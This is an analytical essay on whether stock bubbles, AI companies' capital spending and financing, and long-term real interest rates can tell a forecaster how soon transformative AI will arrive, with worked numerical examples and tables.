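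*Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* (2006) points out that uncertainty about growth raises a share's value. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and investors require a 7% return. If they know that payments will grow by 3% a year, the share is worth 5 / (0.07 − 0.03), or $125. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth $83 in one case and $250 in the other, an average of $167. If investors then learn that growth will be 3%, the price falls by a quarter, to $125, even though 3% is the average of what they had expected.

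*Technological revolutions and stock prices* (2009) explains how good news about a new technology can eventually lead to a fall in stock prices. At first, only a few small companies use the technology. If it fails, most people lose little, so investors don't demand much extra return for the risk. As investors learn that the technology works, the innovative companies' prices rise. But the better it looks, the more likely the whole economy is to adopt it, and then its failures would hurt everyone at once. Investors can't avoid that risk by diversifying, so they demand a higher return, and prices drop.

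Suppose good news raises the expected growth of a share's $5 annual payment from 2% to 4% while investors still require a 7% return. The share price rises from $100 to $167. If adoption then raises the required return to 9%, the price falls back to $100, even though the technology is just as good as investors thought at the peak. In hindsight the chart will look like a bubble, but nobody at the time could have predicted the fall, because nobody knew whether the technology would be adopted.

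Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in the spread of American railways before 1861 and of the internet from 1992 to 2005. The evidence cannot rule out speculation, because investors' required return is as hard to observe as fundamental value. When Chen and colleagues added this kind of learning to one of their simulations, the standard test's false alarm rate rose from 10.4% to 29.0%.

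In Pástor and Veronesi's model, prices fall as wide adoption gets closer, so a crash in AI shares could be a sign that transformative AI had become more likely. But in the model of extrapolating investors, a boom can collapse without any news about the technology. A forecaster who sees only the crash can't tell which has happened, and would have to look directly at AI capability and use.

### What usually follows a large rise

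Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You took a simpler approach in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), without estimating what prices should have been. They picked out American industries between 1926 and 2014 whose shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 run-ups they found, the industry's shares fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

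Average returns after a run-up were still not unusually low, because many of the other industries kept rising. Suppose the 21 industries that crashed ended the two years 40% down, and the average return across all 40 was 10%. The other 19 would have gained about 65% on average. An investor who sold every industry after it doubled would have avoided many crashes but missed gains of about the same total size.

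The economist Eugene Fama, named in the title, had argued that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. The averages support him, but the crash rate supports those who think steep rises are dangerous. Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that volatility, heavy trading, new share issues and the path of the price during the run-up helped predict which industries would crash. Forty cases is a small sample for finding such predictors, and even fewer were independent because related industries often boomed together.

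A forecaster can start from the crash rate. If an industry's shares have doubled and far outperformed the market, a large fall within two years is about as likely as not. A crash in AI shares after such a rise would therefore be ordinary, and would give little reason to conclude that the technology had failed.

### What the peak of March 2000 could tell a forecaster

The Nasdaq peaked on 10 March 2000 and had lost 78% by October 2002. The standard test dates the end of the explosive phase to March 2000, and Sarkar and Wells date it to September 2000. The estimated start dates differ much more. Sarkar and Wells put the start in April 1995, while Chen and colleagues, who remove the effect of technology, put it in December 1999. Since all three end dates fall within about six months of one another, a forecaster could be fairly confident that investors' beliefs changed in 2000.

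The internet kept growing, from about 400 million users in 2000 to about 2 billion in 2010, by the International Telecommunication Union's estimates. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had wanted to predict when the internet would "arrive", meaning the year when half of a population was online. Among American adults, this happened in about 2000, the year prices peaked. For the world, it happened in 2018. The forecaster could not have used the peak to predict the delay, because the peak was the same in both cases.

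The crash should not have changed the forecast much, either. Imagine that in early 2000 the forecaster gave a 60% chance that half the world would be online by 2020. Since crashes follow about half of all large run-ups, the forecaster might have thought a crash 50% likely if that forecast was right and 60% likely if it was wrong. Seeing the crash lowers the estimate to

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 56%

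A larger revision would have needed evidence about the internet itself, such as a fall in traffic or in the number of users, and neither happened.

A forecaster can still compare the dates of a boom with the dates when people revised their timelines, to see whether those people were following the market instead of new results.

The dates of a price boom can also be compared with progress in capability. In Sarkar and Wells' charts, Nvidia's boom ended in August 2024, the same month Gartner declared generative AI past its peak. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September, and progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up. It would therefore have been a mistake to take either event in August as a sign that AI progress was about to slow.

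## How investment and progress affect each other

A high share price lets an AI company raise money cheaply, and the company spends much of that money on the computing power and researchers it needs to produce better models. A forecaster who dismisses AI spending as hype therefore overlooks one of the causes of progress.

Forecasters can also easily count spending twice. METR's time horizon grew while developers were rapidly adding computing power, so anyone who extends the trend already assumes that developers will keep adding it. Record spending is a reason to trust that assumption for another year or two, but not a reason to choose a steeper trend.

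### A loop with weak links

Investors who believe in AI supply money, and developers use it to buy computing power and build better models. Those models bring in revenue, which strengthens investors' belief. This cycle can break at any step.

Funding has already become scarce for weaker borrowers. In October 2026 the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, passed 16%, a level that usually signals distress, Minevich reports. Computing capacity can also arrive late even when it is funded. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

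More computing power might stop producing better models. Patel and Han point out that if synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute for new human text, the main source of the pretraining gains they measured will run out, though they have no particular reason to expect this. Better models might also earn little if competitors force prices down.

Fast-growing revenue doesn't always satisfy investors. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13% after the results, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Alphabet's total revenue and earnings had missed forecasts, and growth in its search business had slowed.

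A fall in investment or progress can grow because each affects the other. If investors withdraw $100 billion, and weaker results then lead to further withdrawals, each 60% as large as the one before, the total withdrawal is 100 / (1 − 0.6), or $250 billion. If each withdrawal were as large as the one before, they would continue until no money was left.

### The state of spending in late 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September and plan to spend $720–740 billion for the year, which leaves about as much for the fourth quarter as they spent in the third. Some of this money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

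These companies used to pay for such projects easily from their own cash. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) cites an estimate by the bond investor PIMCO that capital spending will take about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, uses a higher projection, under which capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow this year. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

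Borrowing has therefore risen. The four companies and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 total, according to Global Rift. The US Federal Reserve also counted more than $3 trillion in commitments that seven companies do not record as debt in their accounts. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt.

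The $3 trillion figure is less alarming than it sounds. Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026) explains that the figure is the most the companies could owe, with no discount for payments due years from now. Most of it consists of their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4%, or roughly $120 billion.

Revenue is also growing quickly. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone. But it has committed at least $518 billion to computing over about a decade, and cannot cancel roughly 80% of that. The commitments equal between seven and eight years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

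### Revenue from outside the industry

Some of the industry's revenue is money that AI companies pay one another. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker buys $8 billion of shares in an AI developer. The developer earns $4 billion from ordinary customers and spends all $12 billion on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $9 billion of that on chips. The three companies report $25 billion in revenue between them, but ordinary customers paid only $4 billion. If the chipmaker stops investing and the others keep spending in the same proportions, total revenue falls to $11 billion, although ordinary customers are buying as much as before.

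To avoid this double counting, a forecaster should count only what customers outside the industry pay for AI, whether they pay a developer or a cloud company. Chip sales to cloud companies and cloud sales to developers are costs of providing those services, so they should be excluded. Signed contracts should count only once customers pay. Anthropic has committed about $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, both of which own shares in Anthropic, but those sums reflect what Anthropic expects to need rather than what its customers have bought.

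The forecaster should then ask where the customers get their money. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two customers. If they resell its models to users who pay the full cost, that revenue is as good a sign of demand as any other. But if they cover their losses with investors' money, part of that revenue depends on the same investor enthusiasm that funds Anthropic.

Suppliers can also support their customers without paying them. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in lease payments on an Ohio data centre campus for OpenAI, and has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032. Nvidia must pay under the Ohio guarantee only if the tenant becomes insolvent or defaults, but it would then face a large bill while losing a major customer. The Bank of England warns that such arrangements can hide who bears the risk, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance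 Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

We can estimate how much revenue the spending needs to produce. If investors require a 15% return and equipment loses 25% of its value each year, every $100 of capital has to earn $40 in its first year, after running costs. The $730 billion that the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026 would have to earn about $290 billion. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year before costs. The actual gap is smaller because the four companies also use their equipment for advertising and ordinary cloud services, but outside revenue still has to grow several times over.

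In the short run, circular financing matters less to progress than to shareholders, because a chip works equally well whether the developer paid for it with money from its own customers or from the chipmaker. But the source of the money affects how long developers can keep buying chips.

### What spending reveals about beliefs

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars presumably expect something in return. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work out how much productivity would have to rise to justify the spending. In their model, the output of the AI sector is

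Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is capital, z is productivity, and α is one third. Companies add capital until the last dollar only just earns the required return and covers depreciation. If productivity doubles, the best amount of capital doubles too, so the amount of capital companies want shows how much they think productivity has risen.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. If that only replaced the 25% of their equipment that wore out each year, they had $620 billion of capital. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion. After allowing for replacements, productivity must have risen by a factor of

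(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

This increase would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of happening in each of 2029 and 2030. One more jump would bring the total gain to 20% of GDP, and two would bring it to 58%. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the spending data don't support the 20% and 58% figures. Even the factor of 2.7 relies on an estimate that spending will reach $1,090 billion in 2027. If 2027 spending only matches the 2026 forecast of $755 billion, the factor is 2.4.

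Wachter and Wachter accept that the spending may reflect excessive optimism or a race in which each company hopes to win most of the market. They repeat the calculation for each company separately and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But this doesn't remove the effect of rivalry. If five companies with 20% of the market each expect to reach 40%, each will triple its capital even if it thinks the market will grow by only 50%. The shares they expect add up to 200% of the market, so most of the companies must be wrong.

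Fear of losing existing business can also justify spending on AI. Suppose a $100 billion data centre would bring in new business worth $60 billion, and without it the company would lose existing business worth $50 billion. Building it costs the company $40 billion overall, which is better than losing $50 billion. So a company that spends $100 billion may expect only $60 billion of new business. Alphabet may be in this position, since some investors fear that AI will take customers from its search engine.

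*Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (Kalyani and Li, 2026) analysed what American companies told investors on quarterly calls and found that all the recent growth in capital and research spending came from the largest companies that spoke positively about AI. But executives who are spending heavily have to sound optimistic to justify it, so the link between optimism and spending doesn't show which came first. A few management teams who watch one another closely also make these spending decisions, so the spending should not count as many independent forecasts.

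Taken at face value, the spending still implies much less than transformative AI. A 5% gain in GDP by 2030 would be a great success for one industry, but far short of a second industrial revolution. The estimate may be too low if managers are investing more cautiously than their beliefs justify. Even so, a forecaster who expects transformative AI soon needs evidence beyond the spending.

### What a funding collapse would do to a timeline

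The length of a delay depends on how much progress comes from computing power and how much from using it more efficiently. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes training after pretraining, are worth another 3.5-fold a year. Growth rates multiply, so we add their logarithms:

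ln 4.5 + ln 3.5 = 1.50 + 1.25 = 2.75

On these figures, computing power accounts for 55% of progress. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at 45% of its old speed.

Patel and Han's small-scale pretraining experiments imply slower gains in efficiency, with data and methods together making training 44 times more efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Computing power would then account for 70% of progress, better data for 19% and better methods for 10%. However, Patel and Han think the main value of new methods was to make much larger training runs possible. Such methods would be worth less if developers could not afford larger runs.

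Whitfill and colleagues also argue that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress slows when the growth of computing power slows. In their main model, halving the growth of computing power (measured in logarithms) halves the growth of the time horizon. If the number of researchers keeps growing at OpenAI's past rate of 1.6-fold a year, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead.

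The table applies these estimates to a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Models had reached a time horizon of one working week by November 2026, and at the long-run doubling time of 196 days they would reach one working year about three years later. Computing power grows 4.5-fold a year before the collapse and again after any recovery. The last three columns give the delay in years.

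| Growth in training compute after the collapse | Duration | Efficiency still grows 3.5× a year | Efficiency still grows 1.9× a year | Efficiency slows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× a year | Three years | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.4× a year | Three years | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| None | Three years | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 2.1× a year | Permanent | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 1.4× a year | Permanent | 2.2 | 3.6 | 10.4 |
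| None | Permanent | 3.6 | 7.1 | Never arrives |

In the worst cases, the most important assumption is how long the collapse lasts. A three-year collapse can't delay anything by more than three years unless developers also lose computing power they already have. The next most important assumption is whether efficiency depends on computing power. If it does, the delay from a three-year collapse roughly doubles, and this dependence matters far more if the collapse is permanent.

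The evidence on that second assumption is thin. Computing power and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but anything else that grew steadily would have fitted the time horizon just as well. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. More computing power lengthened the horizon at a fairly constant rate, but the gains shrank a little for the largest models. When they allowed for this, their forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

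That forecast used OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, in which spending growth slows from about 2028, and predicted that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. Models have since reached a horizon of one working week. Recent doubling times imply that they would reach one working month by the end of 2027, before the slowdown in the forecast begins. A collapse in investment delays distant milestones much more than near ones.

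The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms without much more computing power. If they did, the delays could be shorter than any in the table. On the other hand, developers that run short of cash might move chips from research to serving paying customers, which would set training back more than one would expect from total computing power.

Computing power would also keep growing for a while after spending stopped rising. At 25% annual depreciation, Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that the five companies will have about $1.4 trillion of AI capital at the end of 2026. If they then spent $755 billion every year, that capital would still grow by 28% in 2027 and 16% in 2028, and newer chips would do more work per dollar. A fall in share prices in early 2027 might therefore have little effect on models until 2028 or later.

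### AI winters and leftover fibre

Funders have cut support for AI sharply twice, in periods known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not had the major impact its researchers had promised, and the British government withdrew most of its support. American military funding also became harder to get in the 1970s. The second began around 1987, when the market for Lisp machines (computers specialised for AI programs) collapsed because ordinary workstations had become faster and cheaper.

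Research continued on a smaller scale. By 1989 a group at Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, had trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a type of neural network later used widely for speech recognition and translation. Neural networks became dominant only in the 2010s, once researchers had far more data and computing power.

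The AI winters are imperfect evidence of how funding cuts affect progress. Funders withdrew partly because results were disappointing, so some of the slow progress would have happened anyway. Computers also kept improving throughout because people bought them for offices and games, so AI researchers could wait for better hardware that others paid for.

They could rely on this much less today. According to Wang and Chen, data centres supplied 92% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2026. If AI companies stopped buying, chipmakers would have much less money to design the next generation of chips, so an AI winter today could slow hardware progress as well.

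The telecom crash, however, helped later users such as video and cloud companies, which benefited from the cheap capacity left over from the boom. If the price of renting AI chips fell by 65% in a year, as bandwidth prices did on average after the crash, a developer with an unchanged budget could buy 2.9 times as much computing power. That increase equals about eight months of growth at 4.5-fold a year.

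But AI chips lose value much faster than fibre does. At 25% depreciation a year, less than a third of the equipment's value remains after four years. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus. The buildings and power connections last longer, and they could be very useful to later builders because sites and electricity are already scarce.

### Whether a crash would matter much

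A crash might delay progress only briefly, because models, published methods and trained researchers would survive it. Minevich expects many data centre projects to be in financial distress between 2028 and 2031, but large companies could buy the chips from bankrupt projects, and governments might step in. Jeff Schmid of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City has already asked whether AI is becoming too big to fail, according to The Next Web's *The Fed can’t agree on how worried to be*.

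The case for a long delay is that AI progress has depended on rapid growth in computing power, not just on a large amount of it. If spending stayed at its 2026 level, the industry would still be enormous, but the growth that produced the trend would end. If experiments need ever more computing power and chipmakers also cut their research, progress in algorithms and hardware would slow together.

A purely financial crash would threaten AI progress less than it would threaten lenders, because the largest companies have their own cash to spend. By PIMCO's estimate, they could pay for roughly this year's capital spending without borrowing. They could not increase it by 84% a year, so growth would slow, but computing power would not collapse. A reasonable central estimate is that such a crash would delay a milestone three years away by one to two years. A much longer delay would require spending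 to stay low for many years, most likely because models had stopped improving or customers had found little use for them. Either would be a reason to lengthen a timeline even if investors kept paying.

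## Inferring timelines from interest rates

A few management teams decide how much to spend on AI. Interest rates may reflect the expectations of a much larger group, including people who own no AI shares, because rates depend on how much people everywhere want to save and borrow. The relevant measure is the real interest rate, which is the rate minus expected inflation. The yield on a US Treasury bond whose payments rise with consumer prices is roughly the real interest rate for the years until the bond matures.

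### Why being rich or dead raises the rate

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, and those who expect to be richer may also want to borrow. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. A forecaster can therefore use interest rates without knowing whether investors expect AI to go well or badly.

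Their later paper defines a good outcome as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year and a bad outcome as everyone dying. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. In the interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, March 2026), Halperin called 5% growth "astounding" but said it would be hard to detect from interest rates.

The formula behind the argument comes from comparing two uses of a dollar. Someone can spend it now, or buy a bond and spend the proceeds in a year. If one use were better, people would move money towards it, so at the market rate the two must be worth the same:

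1 = e^r × e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

The bond pays e^r for each dollar invested. The next two terms discount that payment for impatience (ρ) and the yearly risk of extinction (δ). The last term is the value of an extra dollar next year compared with now, where C is consumption and γ measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value they place on an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

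If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the last term equals e^(−γμ + ½γ²σ²). Taking logarithms of the whole equation then gives

r = ρ + δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²

The real interest rate equals impatience, plus extinction risk, plus expected growth multiplied by the dislike of uneven consumption, minus a term for uncertainty, because people who are unsure about the future save as a precaution. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses an equivalent formula that counts extinction risk as part of impatience.

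With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, no extinction risk and no uncertainty, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extinction risk of 5% a year would add five percentage points in either case. Real rates in the data that Chow and colleagues examined had never gone above 5%.

### Whether rates really follow growth

Earlier studies found a modest or even negative link between growth and real rates. Many estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be badly wrong when inflation is changing quickly. Others used short-term rates, which central banks raise to slow the economy. High rates can therefore come before weak growth over a year or two, even if growth determines rates over decades.

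Chow and colleagues avoided these problems by using yields on inflation-linked bonds and, for a larger set of countries, ordinary bond yields minus professional forecasters' predictions of inflation. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default. The forecasts covered 89 countries over about 30 years. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over the next ten years, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was about 0.6 points higher. Comparing changes in expected growth and real rates over time gave estimates from 0.2 to 1, with an average of 0.53.

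Higher growth expectations went with higher real rates in every version, but they explained no more than 10% of the changes in real rates. Extending the average estimate to 30% growth implies a rise in the real rate of about 15 points instead of 28. But the data contain nothing like an AI boom, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds so far outside their range.

A later version of the paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), concludes that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher long-term rates. Andrews and Farboodi describe the 2026 version more cautiously, as showing that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with expected and actual growth. This correlation could arise without any change in saving. If inventions create many good investments, companies will borrow more, which raises rates, and the investments will later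 produce growth.

The evidence about extinction is much thinner. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to a risk that everyone shares.

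### The reading in 2023

In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues fitted a line to past real rates and later growth in four countries. It implied American growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, although they warned that this took the data "far too seriously".

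They offered two explanations. Either transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They relied on the efficient market hypothesis (the "EMH" in their title), which holds that prices already reflect the available information because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by trading on it. They thought markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less, but described their argument as only one of several models a forecaster should use.

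*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) drew a stronger conclusion, calling the one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. But a one-year rate depends on what people expect to consume next year. It would be 1.2% even if everyone were certain that AGI would arrive in 2035, unless that expectation had already led them to save less or invest more. The essay also cited a 30-year rate of 1.6%, which is more relevant but does not justify a probability below 1%.

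### What a chance of transformative AI does to the rate

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain. To see the effect of uncertainty, suppose that a bond pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in 30 years. As before, ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is normally 2%, but now there is a 10% chance that growth will jump to 30% after year 10 and stay there. All rates compound continuously.

In the ordinary future, consumption after 30 years is e^0.6, or 1.8 times today's. In the AI future it is e^(0.2 + 6), or about 490 times today's, so an extra dollar is worth about 1/490 as much as it is now. Investors will pay

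e^(−0.3) × (0.9 × e^(−0.6) + 0.1 × e^(−6.2)) ≈ $0.366

The interest rate is −ln(0.366) / 30, or 3.35%, compared with 3% with no chance of a jump. The future without a jump accounts for more than 99.9% of the bond's price, because an extra dollar is worth very little to people who are 490 times richer.

The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. It also shows the rates that someone would get by mistakenly putting average growth into the formula, and the rates on a 10-year bond if growth might jump after year 5.

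| Chance of a jump to 30% growth | 30-year rate, jump after year 10 | Mistaken 30-year rate from average growth | 10-year rate, jump after year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 10% | 3.35% | 4.87% | 3.78% |
| 25% | 3.95% | 7.67% | 5.09% |
| 50% | 5.30% | 12.33% | 7.73% |
| 90% | 10.57% | 19.80% | 14.33% |
| 100% | 21.67% | 21.67% | 17.00% |

Most of the increase in the 30-year rate comes as investors' certainty rises from 90% to 100%. Until they are nearly certain, the scenarios in which money still matters determine the bond's price.

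There is a simple upper limit on the effect. If money will be worthless in the AI future, which has probability p, a bond that matures in h years loses a share p of its value, and its yearly rate rises by

−ln(1 − p) / h

For a 30-year bond, this limit is 0.35 percentage points at a probability of 10% and 2.3 points at 50%. The figures in the table are almost the same, so it hardly matters for a 30-year bond whether investors expect to become 490 times richer or to go extinct. The limit is three times as high for a 10-year bond because the same loss is spread over a third as many years. Shorter bonds are therefore better for testing short timelines, as long as they mature late enough for AI to have changed people's lives.

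### The reading in 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since 2022. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year rate was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. Commodities Chart's *US 30-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* puts it at 2.67% three days later, with an average of 1.72% since 1999 and a peak of 4.39% in January 2000. YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* puts the 10-year rate at 2.36% in mid-July, compared with a long-term average of 0.99%. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the 10-year rate had reached 2.92% by 16 November.

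The line that Chow and colleagues fitted in 2023 links a 10-year rate of 2.92% to growth of about 4% a year. That would be excellent for the American economy over a decade, but it is far below 30%. Halperin still thinks markets are not confidently predicting transformative AI within five or ten years, though he considers a rapid acceleration possible in the longer run. He calls the method a "simple gut check" that rules out the most extreme growth over a short horizon.

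The worked example supports only that modest conclusion. A 50% chance of 30% growth from late 2031 would add about 4.7 points to the 10-year rate. Without that expectation, the November rate would have been about −1.8%, which is hard to believe when governments and companies are borrowing heavily. So investors as a group probably don't give such a jump in growth a 50% chance.

A 25% chance is much harder to rule out. It would add about 2.1 points to the 10-year rate, which would have been 0.8% without it, close to the long-term average. For the 30-year rate, a 25% chance of a jump after ten years would add 0.95 points. Subtracting that from April's 2.67% leaves 1.72%, the same as the average since 1999.

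This match is not evidence that investors believe in a 25% chance, because the probability inferred from today's rates depends on what rates would be if nobody expected transformative AI. If that rate were 2.4%, the same calculation would give a chance of 8%, and if it were 2.67%, the chance would be zero. Economists disagree about that rate by more than a percentage point.

### Government debt, central banks and data centres

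Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, tried to explain part of the recent increase. They estimate that the US natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They attribute about a fifth of this rise to news about government deficits, and think even that share is probably an overestimate. News from Federal Reserve meetings explains none of the rise. Their estimates of the natural rate fell around AI model releases, so those don't explain it either. They call the rise a puzzle and suggest that economists look for global causes, such as the partial reversal of financial globalisation.

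Apollo's *Think six months ahead* (2026), by the investment firm's chief economist, attributes high long-term rates to inflation and fiscal problems. Halperin thinks the rise in rates since the pandemic is probably mostly due to central banks fighting inflation. These explanations partly concern different things, because yields also include compensation for risk and the effects of current policy. The 30-year real yield rose by about 3.3 points between December 2021 and April 2026, far more than the estimated rise in the natural rate.

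Central bankers disagree even about the direction of AI's effect on interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who raised his estimate of the natural rate modestly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Federal Reserve, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower. If the Fed acts on that view, short-term rates could stay low during an AI boom. This is a good reason to use long-term rates, which depend less on current policy.

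Chow and colleagues reply to all such objections that 30% growth is extreme enough for its effect to outweigh everything else. That is true if investors are nearly certain of such growth, but if they give it a 10% chance, ordinary rate movements can easily hide the effect. The 10-year real rate rose by 0.29 percentage points in the ten days to 16 November, more than a third of what a 10% chance of a jump in growth after five years would add.

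AI spending can also raise rates when nobody expects a transformation. Halperin thinks companies' borrowing for data centres is probably already pushing up interest rates. A forecaster who treated every rise in real rates as a sign of shorter timelines would be using the investment boom as evidence for the beliefs that drive it. If the boom ended, rates might fall even if the prospects for AI hadn't changed.

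### Whether anyone can profit from being right

Market efficiency depends on people being able to profit from mispricing. Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong about AI, traders could make at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. Traders who expected transformative AI could bet that bond prices would fall, and other people who expected it could borrow cheaply and spend the money before it lost its value.

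Critics answer that winning this bet would be pointless, because a trader who is right about AI will soon be dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. The trader could spend more now instead, but even a billionaire cannot spend enough to affect global interest rates. On this view, rates would rise only when tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their plans, so rates reflect what the public expects more than what the best-informed investors expect.

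This objection is too strong, because the trader can profit before AI arrives. Suppose the 30-year real rate rose from 2.67% to 5.3% as other investors came to believe in a 50% chance of transformative AI. A bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about 55% of its value, and a trader who had bet against it could collect the profit while money was still useful. But the bet depends on when other investors change their minds. If they do so only a few weeks before AI transforms the economy, the trader may have paid for many years to keep the position open and have almost no time to enjoy the gain.

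For people who expect transformative AI but think that property will survive it, buying shares in AI companies, which may rise many times over, is more attractive than betting on a change of a few points in interest rates. Their money then affects share prices much more than bond prices, so wealthy investors could expect transformative AI without this showing clearly in real rates.

Investors pay attention to AI, though not always with good judgement. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini described an imaginary 2028 in which AI had replaced office workers and spending had collapsed. American shares fell, and some people blamed the essay. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the episode showed how far ahead markets look, but he was not convinced by the essay's economics, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. If the essay caused the fall, investors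 reacted quickly to a story about AI without checking it very well.

Even in an efficient market, bond prices can turn out to be wrong, and they do not reflect discoveries that AI companies have kept secret. They would be a reasonable summary of what investors know about AI, but a forecaster who has studied capability trends closely might still know something that most bondholders have not considered.

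### When fear lowers the rate

A risk of extinction raises interest rates because nobody would survive to collect the payment. A risk of a catastrophe with survivors lowers them because people save in case they become poor, and government bonds are especially valuable if they still pay.

Suppose the 30-year bond example has a 10% chance that consumption in year 30 will be half of today's, instead of a chance of explosive growth. If consumption halved, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much as now, rather than about half as much, so the rate falls from 3% to 2.2%. A 10% chance of explosive growth raised the rate by only 0.35 points, less than half as much. If investors give each outcome a 10% chance, the rate is about 2.5%, which is still below the 3% it would be if they expected neither.

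The formula has the same feature. With ρ at 1%, γ at 2, growth of 2% and a standard deviation of 2%, the real rate is 4.9%. If AI doubled expected growth to 4% but raised the standard deviation to 15%, the rate would be 4.5%. That is far more uncertainty than people normally have about national consumption, but it would be plausible for investors who thought AI might bring either great wealth or mass unemployment.

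Chow and colleagues accept that greater uncertainty can lower rates. They also point out that their argument does not depend on average growth alone, because the futures in which people are poor count for more. Low rates could therefore mean either that investors expect little from AI or that they expect a great deal from it and are afraid.

### Who gets the gains, and what they buy

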